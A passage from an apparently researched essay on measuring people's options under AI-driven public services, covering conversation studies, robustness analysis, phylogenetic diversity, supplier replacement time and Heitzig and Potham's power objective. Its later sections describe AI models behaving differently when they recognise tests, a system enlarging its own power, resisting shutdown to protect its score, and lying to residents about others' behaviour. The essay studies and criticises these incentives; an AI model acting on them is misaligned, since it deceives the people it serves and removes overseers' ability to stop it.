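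*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same analysis tool to find out who led the work in 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. People led with Claude's help in 72 per cent of them, and Claude worked largely alone in 18 per cent. Claude worked largely alone in 59 per cent of conversations about making slide presentations, but in only 5 per cent of those about personal medical guidance.

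Health therefore looks worse than average in Sharma and colleagues' study and much better than average in Shao and colleagues'. Both results can be right, because a person can lead a conversation towards a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought confirmation of a distorted belief, received it, and built on it. A city that wanted to protect residents' agency would have to decide whether it mattered more that residents were in control or that they were not misled.

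The ratings in the later study also had limited validation. Shao and colleagues tested each rating question on ten public conversations. The model's answers at first matched human labels 56 per cent of the time, and the researchers reworded the questions until the match was perfect. Because they used those ten conversations to write the questions, the perfect match is weak evidence that the model rated the quarter of a million others accurately.

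Neither study measures how many options people have. Sharma and colleagues say their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, and on their account even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation. Both studies also miss people who are affected by AI without talking to it. If an AI system rejects a resident's claim, her loss appears in the transcripts only if she discusses it with Claude.

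### Coverage, cost and error

The table compares the three kinds of measure.

| | Agent's influence | Variety of answers and research | Ratings of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Logs of what an agent reads and does | Repeated answers from many models, or published papers | Private conversations with an assistant |
| Result | Bits | Similarity, size of region covered, or effective number of ideas | Share of conversations at each level |
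| Leaves out | The options of everyone except the agent | Whether people can act on the ideas | Options nobody discusses, and people outside the conversation |
| Cost | About 5% on top of running the agents, in the web test | Low, and open to outsiders | High, and dependent on the company |
| Typical error | Irrelevant activity counts as influence | Shared wording counts as shared ideas | A model misjudges a conversation that nobody can check |

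Limited access and privacy rules make the conversation studies hard to run. Anthropic let three outside groups, including Shao and colleagues, study its data in 2026, and describes the process as slow and resource-intensive. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, after a privacy review. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and the researchers can't read the conversations to check. Some questions that had worked on public conversations gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because the public ones are more casual.

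All three measures also miss changes in people's ability to form their own aims. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that someone can have many options and still lose the capacity to question the futures that an AI system makes attractive. Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. The student's assistant may have taken no action, given varied suggestions and said nothing false, in which case none of the measures would detect a problem.

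### Ranking the city's two plans

The measures may rank Plan One and Plan Two differently. An agent's influence depends on what it is allowed to do, not on how many suppliers a city has. Suppose Plan One's assistant can submit claims, while Plan Two's three assistants can only draft them. Plan One would then probably get the higher influence score, but the city would still have to decide whether the assistant's greater influence was good or bad for residents.

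A measure of variety would probably favour Plan Two, but by less than a count of suppliers would. In Jiang and colleagues' data, answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. If all three suppliers built their services on the same model, Plan Two's advantage could disappear, although residents would still have three companies to choose from.

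Ratings of conversations could favour either plan, partly because they depend on what people talk about. Suppose 8 per cent of personal conversations and 0.5 per cent of all others have at least moderate potential for harm. If personal conversations make up a tenth of the total, the overall rate is 1.25 per cent. If they make up a fifth, it is 2 per cent, even though the assistant behaves the same way. So a plan could look more harmful because residents trusted its assistants with more of their problems. The city could avoid this by comparing the plans topic by topic.

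The measures are more likely to agree about a policy that makes one assistant compulsory and lets it decide claims on its own. The assistant's influence would rise, the variety of advice would probably fall, and residents might hand over more of their decisions. If the city had decided beforehand to count more influence for the assistant against a plan, this agreement would be better evidence than any single score. The three measures would still not be independent, because they all rely on language models to interpret text. None of them would measure residents' right under Plan Two to change supplier, which the city can find by reading the contract.

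## Option measures already used in planning and conservation

Planners have for decades used a method similar to checking a contract for the choices it leaves open. In *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, Gupta and Rosenhead (1968) studied plans for making several investments over a number of years. A plan that looks best today may turn out badly as conditions change, so they looked at how the choice of early investments could protect against this.

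### Scoring the first step

The approach became known as robustness analysis. It belongs to operational research, which uses mathematics to help organisations make decisions. People can revise the later parts of a plan, but its first step commits them, so robustness analysis scores first steps. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis*, the score is

acceptable end-states still reachable after the step / all acceptable end-states.

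*Robustness in Practice* (1986) is a case paper on using the method to plan a region's health services. In an invented example from the same field, a health authority lists ten acceptable arrangements of hospitals and clinics for fifteen years from now. Seven of the ten remain reachable if it starts by opening two clinics, and four if it starts with one large hospital, so the clinics score 0.7 and the hospital 0.4.

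The list can be this short because the authority leaves out bad arrangements and describes the good ones coarsely. The authority has to separate acceptable arrangements from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't have to rank the ten or assign them probabilities. This partly answers Greaves's challenge to counting, since people can often tell whether a future is acceptable without being able to say how good it would be.

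But whoever sets the standard can decide the result. Suppose the finance director insists on a tighter budget that rules out five of the ten arrangements, all reachable only from the clinics. The clinics now keep two of the remaining five open and the hospital keeps four, so their scores become 0.4 and 0.8. Patients might want a different standard, such as one that excludes any arrangement with the nearest emergency department ninety minutes away. The authority should settle the list with patients before scoring anything, and publish the scores under more than one standard.

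Planners can also score a step separately under several futures. If the region's population grows quickly, a different set of arrangements will be acceptable, and the clinics might leave only one of eight open, a score of 0.125. Combining 0.7 and 0.125 into one number would require a probability for rapid growth, which the authority may not have. Even without one, it can see that the clinics are a poor first step if growth is fast.

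*Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, a comment on work by Rosenhead and colleagues, describes robustness as a supplementary criterion for choosing the first decision in a sequence. That role seems right, because if the hospital would save many more lives in its first five years, the authority could reasonably build it despite its lower robustness score.

### Options that expire

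Adaptation pathways, which the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013, include the timing that a robustness score leaves out. They map when each policy will stop working and which others will still be available then. Dutch planners have used them in the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water.

A coastal town might have sea walls that will work until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, after which it will need a storm barrier. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the walls will last 100 years, and if it rises by 10 millimetres a year, they will last 50. The barrier takes 20 years to plan and build, so the town must decide on it by year 80 in the slow case and by year 30 in the fast one. The town can meet either deadline without predicting the rate if it starts work once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, because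 the sea will rise by at most another 20 centimetres before the barrier is finished.

The map also has to include what other people do. If the town lets a developer build houses on the only suitable site for the barrier, it loses that option even if the sea hasn't risen.

Lead time is the most useful thing that pathways add to a count. If an option takes twenty years to carry out, the town can lose it by not starting twenty years before it needs it. A count taken during those twenty years would still include the option if it ignored lead time.

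### The branches of a family tree

Conservationists can't list acceptable end-states in this way, because nobody knows which species will prove useful. Some benefits are unexpected. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people*, for example, attributes higher coffee yields to insect-eating birds. Many biologists therefore favour phylogenetic diversity (PD), the total length of the branches that join a set of species on their evolutionary tree. Species inherit features from shared ancestors, so a species that has evolved separately for a long time probably has more features found nowhere else.

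Suppose species A and B separated 10 million years ago, their shared lineage separated from that of C 40 million years ago, and the lineage of all three separated from that of D 100 million years ago. Their evolutionary tree has six branches.

| Branch | Length in millions of years |
|---|---|
| A alone | 10 |
| B alone | 10 |
| Shared by A and B | 30 |
| C alone | 40 |
| Shared by A, B and C | 60 |
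| D alone | 100 |

The four species together have a PD of 250. Losing A removes 10 and losing D removes 100. Losing both A and B removes 50, because the branch they share is lost too. If there is money to save only two species, saving A and D keeps 200 of the 250, while saving A and B keeps 110. In Nehring and Puppe's terms, each branch is a feature and its length is the feature's weight.

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, counts the "maintenance of options" among the benefits people get from nature, and uses PD as an indicator of it. IPBES divides each branch's length equally among the species that descend from it, and reports the share that belongs to threatened species (Gumbs, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023, *Indicators to monitor the status of the tree of life*). In the example, A gets 10 + 30/2 + 60/3 = 45. If only A is threatened, the indicator is 45/250, or 18 per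 cent, although A's extinction would remove only 4 per cent of the tree.

Gumbs and colleagues avoid this overestimate by multiplying the length of each branch by the probability that every species descended from it will die out:

expected loss = Σ (branch length × p₁ × p₂ × …) / total length.

The probabilities come from the Red List, the standard international list of species' extinction risk. A critically endangered species gets 0.97, an endangered one 0.485, and each safer category half the one before. If A is critically endangered, and we ignore the small risk to the others, the expected loss is 9.7/250, or 3.9 per cent. If B becomes critically endangered as well, the loss is (9.7 + 9.7 + 30 × 0.97²)/250, or 19 per cent. B's decline adds so much because the branch it shares with A is lost only if both species go extinct, and B had been safe. Pangolins are a real example, since all eight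 species are threatened and they share a long branch.

With this method, Gumbs and colleagues estimated the expected loss at 21.6 per cent for cycads (an ancient group of seed plants), 10.1 per cent for mammals and 7.1 per cent for birds. The figure for mammals rose by about 30 per cent between 1996 and 2020. Multiplying the probabilities treats extinctions as independent, so the true expected loss is higher if one threat, such as a new disease, could kill all the species on a branch.

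When governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022, they listed expected loss of PD as an indicator for both Goal A, on extinction, and Goal B, on nature's benefits to people. An expert group later removed it from Goal B, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary of proposed changes the list of component and complimentary indicators* (2024). In the Convention's *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2025), it appears only under Goal A, as an optional indicator. IPBES treats PD as a measure of options, but the framework that governments report on now uses it only to track extinction.

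### Testing the measure against traits

Before governments adopted PD as an indicator, researchers had tested how well it works, with mixed results. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested whether choosing species by PD preserves a wider range of traits than choosing them at random, using data on 4,616 mammals, 9,993 birds and 1,536 tropical fish. For mammals and birds, the traits were diet, body mass, time of activity and foraging height. A species' traits determine its position in an abstract space, and the functional diversity of a set of species is the volume it spans in that space.

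Within each family of species, and within each square of a world map, Mazel and colleagues chose a tenth of the species, then two tenths, and so on. They did this in three ways: to get the highest PD, to get the highest functional diversity, and at random, 1,000 times over. They then scored PD by how much of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice it closed:

(choice by PD − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

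The average score was 18 per cent. If random choice spans 50 units of trait space and the best choice spans 80, this score means that choosing by PD spans 55.4. Mazel and colleagues also describe the result as a gain of 18 per cent relative to random choice, which is easy to misread, because the PD set in this example spans only about 11 per cent more than a random one.

Sets chosen by phylogenetic diversity (PD) had more functional diversity on average than random sets in 88 per cent of the families and map squares. In single comparisons, a PD set had more functional diversity than a random set 64 per cent of the time and less 36 per cent of the time. The 64 per cent figure is more relevant to anyone who makes such a choice only once, as a government usually does.

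PD failed for two main reasons. In the Sahara, the cheetah and a small desert cat are closely related but have very different traits. Choosing by PD tends to keep only one of them, and if it keeps the small cat, the set loses a large predator. In New Guinea, many bat species have similar traits but diverged long ago, so choosing by PD keeps them all and gains little trait diversity.

In *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019) replied that phylogenetic diversity is meant to represent all the features of a species, including unknown ones, and not four ecological traits. Researchers have found a possible treatment for stroke damage in the venom of a funnel-web spider, and a substance in the milk of Tasmanian devils that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Data on diet and body mass would not have pointed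 to either discovery. Owen and colleagues also warned that choosing species separately in each region can leave some unprotected in every region. In their analysis of 94 threatened corals, 22 would be left out unless at least one reef region could protect ten or more species.

In *Reply to*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) accepted that other traits might give different results, and said they had never called for conservationists to abandon phylogenetic diversity (PD). But they wanted data rather than anecdotes about its benefits. They also pointed out that half of their study had compared whole families worldwide, with similar results.

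Both sides have a point, and their disagreement applies to any count of unknown options. Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, notes that if the features include undiscovered ones, defenders of PD can dismiss any test as incomplete. Recorded uses of species allow a partial test. Gumbs and colleagues cite a study of plants in South Africa's Cape region, where choosing by PD kept more plants with known benefits than choosing by the number of genera. In another study, choosing by PD protected more benefits, and a wider variety of them, than choosing at random. These results are closer to what "option value" means than a test on body mass, although known uses may be a poor guide to unknown ones.

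Counting species might work almost as well as measuring evolutionary or functional diversity. NatureServe's *Conserving species diversity also conserves evolutionary and functional diversity* summarises a study of land vertebrates in the Americas, which found that targeting the more complicated measures may be unnecessary, especially since doing so can be so costly. Cardillo describes a study of plants in the Pyrenees in which the link between PD and functional diversity largely disappeared after researchers controlled for the number of species.

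The tree is uncertain too. In simulations that Cardillo reviews, estimates of PD were wrong by 6 to 14 per cent on average, and 8 or 9 of 100 groups of species were wrongly included in or left out of the top ten. For some Australian plants, the areas of highest PD are in a different part of the continent when researchers measure branches by genetic change instead of time. Gumbs and colleagues handle part of this problem by repeating each calculation on 100 versions of the tree.

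### What made these measures usable

Robustness analysis and PD avoid most of the difficulties of counting futures because they start from a list that someone can complete. The health authority has ten arrangements, and the biologists have a list of named species, along with published evolutionary trees and a public record of extinction risk. The website *Phylogenetic Diversity indicator* advises countries to have both tree data and extinction-risk data for more than 80 per cent of the species in a group. *PhyloNext* reports that scarce data and complicated software still make accurate figures hard to produce.

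It also helps that these measures inform decisions without determining them. A country can leave PD out of its report, and a health authority can overrule a robustness score, so an error in the number doesn't automatically become an error in policy. But the measures may also have little influence. By Cardillo's account, researchers have cited the original paper on PD more than 4,500 times, but there is little sign that it has affected conservation practice. The best-known programme based on evolutionary history scores individual species, which the public finds easier to care about.

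AI policy can meet some of these conditions. A city buying an AI service can list the acceptable replacements and publish a score next to cost and safety without binding itself to the result. A national government comparing all the futures its country could reach by 2050 has no such list.

Agreeing on a tree is harder. The city could draw one for AI services by recording which of them use the same underlying model or data centres. But the branches of the evolutionary tree can all be measured in time, and there is no similar common unit for deciding how much a shared model should count compared with a shared data centre.

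An ancestral branch disappears only when all its descendants have died out, whereas AI services can all fail because the model they share becomes unavailable. If three suppliers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of closing, the chance that the city loses all three is 1 in 8,000. If all three depend on one model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that its developer withdraws it, the chance is at least 1 in 50. A score that multiplied the suppliers' separate risks, as the PD indicator does for species, would miss nearly all of that risk.

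### The time and cost of replacing a supplier

A city can learn more by recording how long it would take to replace its AI supplier and what that would cost. It should count the time from the decision to leave until another service handles the same claims to the same standard. This period includes moving the records, connecting the new service to the benefits database, retraining staff, and running both services side by side for a while. The cost should include staff time as well as fees.

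These figures turn a list of suppliers into something like a robustness score. Suppose the city has three acceptable replacements, which would take 4, 9 and 20 months to bring in, and the present supplier must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. Two of the three are available in time, so the score is 0.67. If the city can't afford the quickest one, the score falls to 0.33.

Lead time matters for planned changes too. Under Plan Two, residents can choose again every five years. A new supplier that needs 20 months to prepare must know by month 40 that it will be on the list, so a city that waits until the last few months to decide has in effect already ruled that supplier out.

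The trend in replacement time may be more useful than its level. As caseworkers get used to the assistant, they forget how to process claims without it, and the office builds more of its procedures around one company's software. Replacing the assistant might take 4 months in the first year, 8 in the second and 15 in the third, while the number of suppliers stays at three.

Officials and suppliers will probably underestimate these times, so the city should test them, for example by having another supplier handle 500 claims for a month. The test costs money, and 500 simple claims may go smoothly when 50,000 mixed ones would not. When the city changes supplier, it can compare the estimate with the time the change took, whereas nobody can compare PD with the undiscovered features of a species.

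A short replacement time does not mean that the replacements differ much from the present service, or that residents could manage the change. The city might switch in 4 months while some residents go a month without benefits, so it should also record how long the change takes for residents.

A national government could collect the same figures from hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces to learn which of them could not function for long if a particular AI company failed or raised its prices. The figures would cover only dependence on suppliers. Some of the losses that worry MacAskill and Ord, such as a permanent dictatorship, have no replacement time that anyone could test in advance.

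## What happens when the count becomes a target

Replacement time is a useful figure as long as nobody gains much by changing it. If the city awarded contracts partly for short replacement times, a supplier could help a friendly rival practise on the 500 test claims. The figure would improve, but the city would depend on the supplier as much as before. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that once people know how others will assess them, they start working on the measure instead of what it is meant to measure.

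*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this problem is worse for AI. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran during it. That software had to be designed by engineers, who can refuse or make mistakes. An AI model can adapt to its tests without anyone deciding that it should, because test results feed back into its training. More capable models are also better at spotting artificial tests, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

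A measure can still be of some use even if, as Gasser and colleagues claim, every measure decays under enough pressure. OpenAI describes a study of models that often try to work out what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the test results were inaccurate. But models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

An option count is harder to check than either kind of test. Inspectors can check an emissions test by measuring a car's exhaust on an ordinary road, but nobody can directly count the options a city's residents really have.

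### Padding the menu

The simplest way to raise a count is to add choices that hardly matter. Suppose a resident's effective number of attainable goals is 5, with ζ at 2, and one of those goals is a review by a human official, which she has a 0.5 chance of getting. Raising that chance to 0.9 increases her number to 5.56, a gain of 0.15 bits. If the goal list also includes ten letter layouts, letting her choose any of them increases her number from 5 to 15, a gain of 1.58 bits. A system that maximised her number would start with the layouts, which are also much cheaper to provide.

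Heitzig and Potham prove a limit on menu length for a single choice, but that limit depends on how often people choose wrongly, not on whether the options are worth having. A resident who rarely chooses wrongly could therefore still get a long list of trivial options.

Measuring how much options differ makes it harder to pad the count, but a system can still learn to produce superficial differences. The language models that avoided clichés, for example, did so mostly by changing their wording. A supplier paid for variety could likewise get much of the money by rewording its letters.

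### Choosing a flattering model

A score can also rise because somebody changes the world model. Suppose Plan One's supplier assumes that residents pick the service plan they want 95 per cent of the time. With ζ at 2, the effective number is 8 × 0.95² = 7.2. If residents actually succeed 60 per cent of the time, it is 8 × 0.6² = 2.9, so the supplier's assumption more than doubles the score without helping anyone.

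Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the model, setting its level of detail or choosing its goals could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. They ask independent researchers to look for such faults, but do not prove that wishful thinking would result or estimate how likely it is.

Sometimes a prediction makes itself true. If the model predicts that few residents will ask for home visits, the system may arrange fewer of them. Waiting times then grow, residents stop asking, and the records match the prediction. Comparing the model's predictions with what happened would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the city would have to offer prompt visits to some residents and see how many accepted.

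The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's proposal carries a subtler risk because it lets people's skill at choosing vary with the situation. This gives the system a reason to put people in situations where they choose well, for example by giving them clear information. But if the system estimates skill from how predictable people are, it could raise the estimate by steering everyone towards the same habits.

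### Enlarging the system's own power

Heitzig and Potham also expect that a system might gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. For example, if it published all its research but only it could understand some of the results, it would gain much more power than people would, though they would gain a little. They offer this conjecture without formal analysis and question whether it would be a problem as long as people's power also grew.

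New options that depended on the system's continued cooperation would be a problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain accessible even when other agents, rather than the person concerned, bring it about. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts a goal as attainable if the person would achieve it with the system's help, so it can give a resident a high score even when she could do almost nothing alone.

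This also gives the system an incentive to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyse a toy model in which one person can do more with the system than without it, and might pause it or shut it down permanently. The ability to pause the system adds one bit, because the person can combine either choice with any other goal. If the system's help adds 10 bits and it predicts that it will be paused a tenth of the time, the pauses remove one bit on average, which cancels the gain. If it predicted longer pauses, it would score higher by preventing them.

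Because a permanent shutdown would end the system's help, the system prevents shutdown under most settings of the model, though it usually allows pauses. These results rest partly on approximations and numerical simulation, and they may not carry over to a world with many people and several AI systems. Still, the reasoning is simple enough to take seriously. A system that is more useful according to its own model has more reason to resist interruption.

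Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. This defence is weak because people most need to stop a system when its measure or its model is wrong, and then the calculation that favours keeping it running is wrong too.

### Shaping what people believe about each other

They also conjecture that the system might mislead people about how others will behave. This could be useful when people would all do better by cooperating but do not trust one another to.

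Suppose residents book spare appointments because they expect everyone else to, so each has only a 0.6 chance of getting an appointment when they need one. An assistant falsely tells them all that the hoarding has stopped. They cancel their spare bookings, and the chance rises to 0.9. With ζ = 2, the appointment's contribution to each resident's effective number rises from 0.36 to 0.81.

Unlike the letter layouts, this is a real gain, because residents do get more appointments. But they have lost the ability to decide based on the truth, and the effective number does not include that loss. If they later discovered the lie, they might also stop believing the assistant when it told them something important.

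### How far the remedies go

Heitzig and Potham want the system to use soft maximisation, which means choosing actions at random but favouring those with better scores, rather than always taking the one with the highest score. At a low setting, an action is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores one bit less, and at a higher setting it is 32 times as likely. The randomness is meant to limit the damage when an action scores well only because the measure or the model is wrong.

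How much soft maximisation helps depends on the setting and on how many choices the system makes. Suppose a system has 100 sound actions with equal scores and one harmful action that wrongly scores 3 bits more. It picks the harmful action 8 times in 108, or about 7 per cent of the time, at the low setting and 99.7 per cent of the time at the higher one. Even at the low setting, a system that faced this choice 60 times would have a 99 per cent chance of picking the harmful action at least once. Soft maximisation is therefore poor protection against harm that nobody can undo. A low setting also makes the system more likely to choose actions that it correctly rates as bad.

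The 2025 version includes a small simulation of soft maximisation. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it did not know. The objective can therefore produce useful help, but the simulated world had only one person and little to exploit, so the result provides almost no evidence about gaming.

A second remedy is to use the measure as a constraint. The system pursues some other aim, but may take only actions that leave people's long-term power at least as high as it would be if their power stayed at today's level. This removes the incentive to keep pushing the score higher. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. In an epidemic, for example, every available action might reduce people's power, and the designers would have to specify what the system should do then.

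A constraint on the total also permits bad exchanges. If a resident loses a review that she had a 0.9 chance of getting, her effective number falls by 0.81. One new letter layout adds 1, so the system can remove the review and still satisfy the constraint. The relative reachability measure avoids this because it counts only losses. A city could get much the same protection by listing the options that matter most, including the ability to stop the AI system, and forbidding any reduction in any of them. This constraint would be less general but much harder to game.

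Heitzig and Potham also suggest subtracting penalties from the score. One, meant to discourage lying, would grow with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the model predicts they will do. But in the appointments example, residents stop hoarding because they believe others have stopped, so the false statement becomes true, the gap closes, and the penalty disappears. The penalty works better when people would go on hoarding whatever they believed about others. Even then, someone has to find out what people believe and decide how large the penalty should be.

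One proposed remedy for dependence is to build a small chance of breakdown or corruption into the system's world model. This would give the system a reason to teach residents to manage without it, and perhaps to leave them a way of stopping it that a corrupted version could not remove. The effect depends on the size of that chance, which nobody knows. A designer who set it at one in a billion would satisfy the rule but barely change the system's behavior.

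Gasser and colleagues want overseers to use several measures that constrain one another, to check regularly whether each still tracks what it should, and to let measures expire unless someone revalidates them. The city could publish residents' effective number of options, the share of people who got a human review when they tried, and the time needed to replace the supplier. If the first figure rose for three years while the other two got worse, officials would have reason to distrust it, but a single score combining all three would hide the conflict.

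This seems the most practical remedy for a city, though the essay argues for it without testing it. Several measures can share a flaw, particularly if they all rely on the supplier's records. Expiry dates also give the supplier a chance to lobby for an easier measure, so the people who revise the measures should not depend on the supplier for their jobs or data.

### Never closing an option

A government can also make the opposite mistake and protect options so carefully that nobody ever uses them. Suppose a city owns a site that could hold a hospital, a school or a park. While it waits, it has three options, and once it builds the hospital it has one. An official who maximised the plain count of options would leave the site empty for ever, and residents would get none of the three.

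Attainability partly corrects this, because a goal that the city always postpones is not attainable. Heitzig and Potham illustrate the trade-off between checking an order and acting on it quickly with a toy model, in which a person orders a system to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The system can ask for confirmation, and starts again if the answers conflict. Each answer takes one step, which reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the system obeys at once, the person's attainability is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation before obeying raises it to 0.96, which is the best result, since asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the delay.

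The best number of confirmations depends on how much delay matters. If each step of delay reduced value by only 0.1 per cent, the best system would ask for about two, and that number would keep rising as the loss approached zero. This is awkward for people who want to give the distant future nearly full weight, because doing so also makes a system slower to carry out an irreversible decision.

Some decisions are valuable because they are final. A forum post, *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, raises the worry that an AI system devoted to empowering people might forbid choices it considers inferior, such as going to live alone in the mountains. A system that counted people's options could object on the same grounds to someone entering a monastery or having a fourth child.

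People also remove options to avoid temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled someone who may prefer a smaller menu even if she expects to resist the extra option, because resisting takes effort. They value a menu A as

max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

where u is how good an option is when there is no temptation, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose working has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while reading gossip has a u of 4 and a v of 3. The menu with only work is worth 10. With both options, the person still works, but the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The menu with only gossip is worth 4.

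Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people with this pattern of preferences. Subjects did a tedious attention task for pay and could be tempted to give up some of the money to read a sensational story by another person in the room. They first ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice of whether to read it, and the story for certain. A random procedure then gave the choice to some who had preferred no access.

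Depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, between 23 and 36 per cent of subjects ranked having no access to the story first, having the choice to read it second and getting the story last. Almost all of them predicted that they would resist, and only one read the story when given the choice, compared with over 20 per cent of the other subjects. Only 2.5 per cent showed the pattern of people who want the story removed because they expect to give in. Subjects as a whole did worse on the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took effort.

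For these subjects, adding an option they would never take made the menu worse, even though it would increase a plain count of options. But the experiment tested only one temptation in a laboratory, and Toussaert cites another study, on work contracts, that found no preference for commitment. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, concludes that there is arguably little evidence of such a preference outside the laboratory. Behavioural economists created most formal commitment schemes, and these schemes remain fairly small.

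The experiment also does little to justify officials removing options from other people. Ferreira and colleagues note that subjects who choose their own menus keep their freedom overall. A resident who asks her assistant to hide gambling advertisements is using an option, but she loses one if it hides them without asking her. Toussaert is more sympathetic to public restrictions, and argues that a smoking ban could help former smokers who would have resisted smoking anyway. To justify a ban, that benefit has to outweigh the loss to people who want to smoke.

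### Commitments that open other options

Promises, constitutions and treaties all work by removing choices. A constitution can stop a government from cancelling elections, and a treaty can ban a weapon for every country that signs it. Defenders of option counting can reply that such commitments create more options later. For example, a borrower who can bind herself to repay can buy a house with a loan that lenders might refuse her if she were free to walk away.

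Heitzig and Potham prove a version of this for an AI system and one perfectly rational person. Until the system commits to a course of action, the person has to allow for anything it might do. If it commits to the course it would have taken anyway, she can plan around that course, so her attainabilities stay the same or rise. The system loses nothing by committing, because it gives up only actions it would not have taken. In practice, people misunderstand commitments, and circumstances change so that a ruled-out action becomes the best one.

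The reply also fails for some ordinary promises. Suppose Ann promises to lend Ben her van on Saturday. His chance of moving house that day rises from 0.6 to 0.95. With ζ at 2, this adds 0.54 to his effective number. Ann gives up a 0.95 chance of using the van herself, which subtracts 0.90 from hers. The total falls, although the promise is worth making if Ann has no plans for Saturday. This is true even if Ben never returns the favour.

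A commitment widens options when other people believe it and respond in ways that open more options than it closed. Those options may go to someone other than the person who made the commitment. A constitution can protect people for generations, but those who inherit it did not agree to its limits, and they may lose options that the people who wrote it never wanted.

The city can apply this test to the length of its contracts. If it could dismiss a supplier at a week's notice, it would be freer to change suppliers, but perhaps only one company would bid. A five-year commitment might attract three bidders, because each would have time to recover the cost of connecting its service to the benefits database. Giving up the right to cancel would then widen residents' choice. If a twenty-year commitment attracted the same three bidders, the extra fifteen years would remove options without adding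 any.

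## What research would have to show before a count guides decisions

The city can ask suppliers whether a five-year contract attracts more bidders than a one-week one, but it has no such easy way to check whether an option count measures residents' options. Psychologists have the same problem measuring intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning whether its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. AI researchers now ask this about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to score AI models.

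Language-model benchmarks have a poor record on validity so far. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them. About 78 per cent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence of validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract things indirectly, and recommends defining the concept before designing the test. For an option count, the concept could be "the number of different services that a resident who wanted one could get within a month", which, unlike "how much choice residents have", is specific enough for a measure of it to be wrong.

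A valid measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing, and agree less with measures of different things. To check this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, but knowledge benchmarks produced much the same orders, so the two may not measure separate abilities. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another. One, BBQ, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias.

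Benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal also tended to rank models alike if they used a language model to grade the answers. Once Desai and colleagues accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject agreed no more than benchmarks on different subjects. When they distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, subject did matter, but half as much as format. Two option counts that both use a language model to sort scenarios might therefore agree only because they share a grader. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because parts of a broad concept may change independently. If a city government gains options while its residents lose them, a sound count of the government's options would rise while a sound count of the residents' options would fall.

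### Redescribing the same futures

A count's ranking of policies should stay the same when descriptions change in ways that make no difference to anybody. To test this, researchers could give three teams the same four policies and have each team write its own questions about the future at an agreed level of detail. Editors would then reword scenarios, split some options and merge others. The count fails if two policies swap places in the ranking after an edit that a separate panel, without seeing the scores, considers trivial.

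So far researchers have tested little beyond changes in wording. EELMA, the program by Song and colleagues, stayed accurate when a language model reworded the descriptions in two games. But rewording a square's coordinates is a far easier test than dividing a country's future more finely.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) considers an agent that edits its own model of the world. Exact empowerment treats two versions of the model as different even if they lead to identical behaviour, so the paper compares versions by which goals they allow the agent to achieve. Researchers could similarly count futures that allow the same goals as one, though the count would then depend on which goals they list.

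### Small worlds with known answers

In a small enough world, a computer can list every state and calculate the exact count, so researchers can check an estimate against it. The estimator's designers should not see the test worlds in advance. An estimator fails if it ranks states with clearly different counts in the wrong order, or if its errors grow quickly with the size of the world, because nobody can check its estimates in the large worlds that matter. EELMA has passed an easy version of this test in two games.

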